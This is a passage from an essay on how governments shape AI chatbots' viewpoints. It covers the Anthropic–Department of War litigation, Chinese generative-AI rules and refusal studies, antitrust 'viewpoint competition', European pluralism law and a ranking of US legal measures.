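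An investigation can influence a company even if it never reaches court. Answering investigators' demands takes lawyers and time, which a developer can avoid by making its chatbot refuse to rank presidents. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of enforcement to make private companies punish or suppress speech on the government's behalf. A federal appeals court applied a related principle in 2025 when it upheld an injunction against Texas's investigation of Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised the social network X.

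Other inquiries don't depend on which side an answer favours. In December 2025 attorneys general from both parties asked AI companies to deal with "sycophantic and delusional" answers, partly because of the danger to children. A test for flattery can apply the same standard whether the user is a Democrat or a Republican.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most serious American dispute was about what a company said in public, not what its chatbot said to users. The military had been using Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and both sides argued their case in the press.

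On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or possibly use a wartime production law to force it to comply. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published a refusal on February 26. The next day, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it, including work unrelated to defence.

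The department objected mainly that a supplier wanted a veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a four-page memo that AI models are hard to inspect, so the military has to trust whoever makes them. He feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department's position, arguing that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

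Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. To win a retaliation claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

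Lin found that the government hadn't proved this. Claude's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting and received a top-secret facility clearance. The first talk of a supply chain risk came after the dispute became public. Michael told Anthropic "we are very close here" on March 4, a day after Hegseth formally approved the designation. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the military has deployed it. New models could in theory contain hidden flaws, but the government conceded that this was equally true of other companies' models.

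Judge Lin's ruling leaves the Defense Department free to buy from another company. It doesn't decide two questions that matter more for the marketplace argument. The first is whether the government discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. The second, as EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes, is whether a company's limits on how people use its technology are protected speech.

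Anthropic lost in the other court a month later, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution, since weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court probably would, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

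Other companies have reason to pay attention while the courts disagree. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by the industry group CCIA, argues that contractors now know less about what could make them a supply chain risk. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A smaller developer might not survive such a loss, and it could reasonably decide to keep its disagreements with the government private. AI companies would then express a narrower range of views in public, even if nobody ordered a chatbot to change an answer.

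### Chinese rules in models used abroad

China's government does not claim to exercise restraint. Its 2023 rules on generative AI ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or damages national unity, along with discrimination and false information. The government says the rules protect national security and the public interest while letting the industry develop. Many governments would agree with some of these bans, but in China the ruling party also decides what counts as a threat to the state, and a user who doubts its decision can't turn to a competing domestic AI system that ignores the rules.

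The rules formally apply only to services for the public in China, but when a company trains one model for customers at home and abroad, they will also have some effect on users abroad. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers, which are a bigger problem for users than refusals, because users can at least tell from a refusal that something is missing.

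The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American comparison models. The center is part of a government that wants American models to outcompete foreign ones, so independent replication would be useful. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in both studies.

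People outside China can undo some of this, because DeepSeek releases its models' weights. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 topics that the original avoided. But someone has to know which topics to test, and a developer in Kenya or Brazil who downloads a Chinese model to build a farming assistant probably won't check its answers about Taiwan.

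Chinese models could still add to the variety of viewpoints available worldwide. DeepSeek has no reason to soften its models' answers about the American government, and American companies have little reason to soften theirs about the Chinese government. Someone who consults both countries' models may find each useful on subjects where the other's developer is under pressure. People inside China benefit much less, because the leading American chatbots are not officially available there.

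### Antitrust for viewpoints

In July 2025 the US Justice Department also argued that the antitrust laws protect competition between viewpoints, as one aspect of the quality of news. It did so in a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view of the law in someone else's lawsuit. Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group once led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had sued the *Washington Post*, the BBC, the Associated Press and Reuters over the Trusted News Initiative, a partnership against misinformation. The group alleged that the partners had worked with technology platforms to suppress competing publishers' reports on subjects such as Covid-19. The department took no position on whether the allegations were true.

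*Associated Press* gives this theory some support because the Court treated an agreement that handicapped rival papers as a restraint of trade. If newspapers secretly agreed to keep competitors off the platforms where readers find news, readers would have a harder time finding those competitors' reporting. But newsrooms also have good reasons to warn each other about hoaxes, and a court that looked only at which views lost readers could mistake ordinary fact-checking for a conspiracy.

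Prosecutors can also choose their targets for political reasons. The Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, demanded documents from Media Matters in 2025 for an inquiry into advertising boycotts. A federal judge blocked the demand that August, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech.

Antitrust law can do less to keep chatbots from becoming alike than the phrase "viewpoint competition" suggests, because its main ban on restraints of trade requires an agreement, and rival chatbots can become alike without one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might be breaking the law if they agreed on a list of political claims that all their chatbots would reject, but they wouldn't be if each company reached a similar list on its own.

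### Europe's duty to secure pluralism

European law gives the state a different role. The European Court of Human Rights interprets the right to free expression as requiring governments to protect a variety of views, and has called the state the "ultimate guarantor" of pluralism, especially in broadcasting. In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), it held that Italy had to provide a legal framework that made pluralism effective. Germany's constitutional court reasoned in 1981 that the legislature couldn't leave broadcasting to the free play of market forces, which is almost the opposite of Holmes's position in his dissent.

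This view offers more to people when the market doesn't give them a range of viewpoints. In an American town with one newspaper, readers can only hope that a competitor appears or that the owner is fair. A European government can fund public broadcasters, limit mergers and require broadcasters to carry more than one side.

In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a decision by Moldova's regulator to revoke a television channel's licence. The regulator had repeatedly found that the channel's news favoured one party, while the channel called itself a voice of the opposition. The court upheld the decision partly because the channel had received lighter penalties first and could challenge them before judges. Those safeguards matter because a less independent regulator could use the same power to silence the government's critics.

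Newer European laws extend the concern with pluralism to digital companies. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to media pluralism. The European Media Freedom Act requires countries to examine how media mergers affect pluralism. Under German media law, large online intermediaries must explain how they select content and may not unfairly disadvantage journalistic sources. Legislators designed these duties mainly for broadcasters, feeds and search results, so it is uncertain how far they apply to a chatbot that writes its own answer. The Munich ruling adds to the uncertainty because a company that is legally responsible for its chatbot's words as its own looks more like a publisher than an intermediary.

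### Which measures American courts might accept

An American government that wanted more balanced information from AI would face much tighter limits. Subsidies are the safest place to start, because paying for one person's speech doesn't stop anyone else from talking, but they still have to be open to all sides. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a public university that paid for student publications couldn't refuse to pay for a Christian one. A programme that offered computing time to new developers would have the same problem if officials rejected applicants for their politics.

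Disclosure requirements are harder to judge. Courts often allow laws that make sellers state plain facts about their products, such as the terms of a service, but they are more suspicious when the subject is controversial. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. Requiring a company to publish its system prompt or the date of its last update would therefore be legally safer than requiring it to declare that its chatbot leans left. A government agency can avoid this problem by testing chatbots and publishing the results itself, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did with DeepSeek, although half the public may not trust the agency.

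The main options, from safest to riskiest, look roughly like this:

| Measure | Legal risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for new developers | Low | Choosing recipients by viewpoint |
| Antitrust action against agreements or monopolies that exclude rivals | Low | Choosing targets by viewpoint |
| Required disclosure | Moderate | Making companies describe their own politics |
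| Conditions on government purchases | Moderate | Reaching what the company offers everyone else, or punishing its public statements |
| Orders to balance answers | Very high | Applying only to companies that criticised officials |

The ranking assumes that courts will treat a chatbot's answers as somebody's protected speech. If they treated the answers as only a product, disclosure requirements would be much easier to defend, and an order to balance answers would no longer fail automatically under *Tornillo*. Officials would still have to decide which views on the minimum wage a balanced answer includes.
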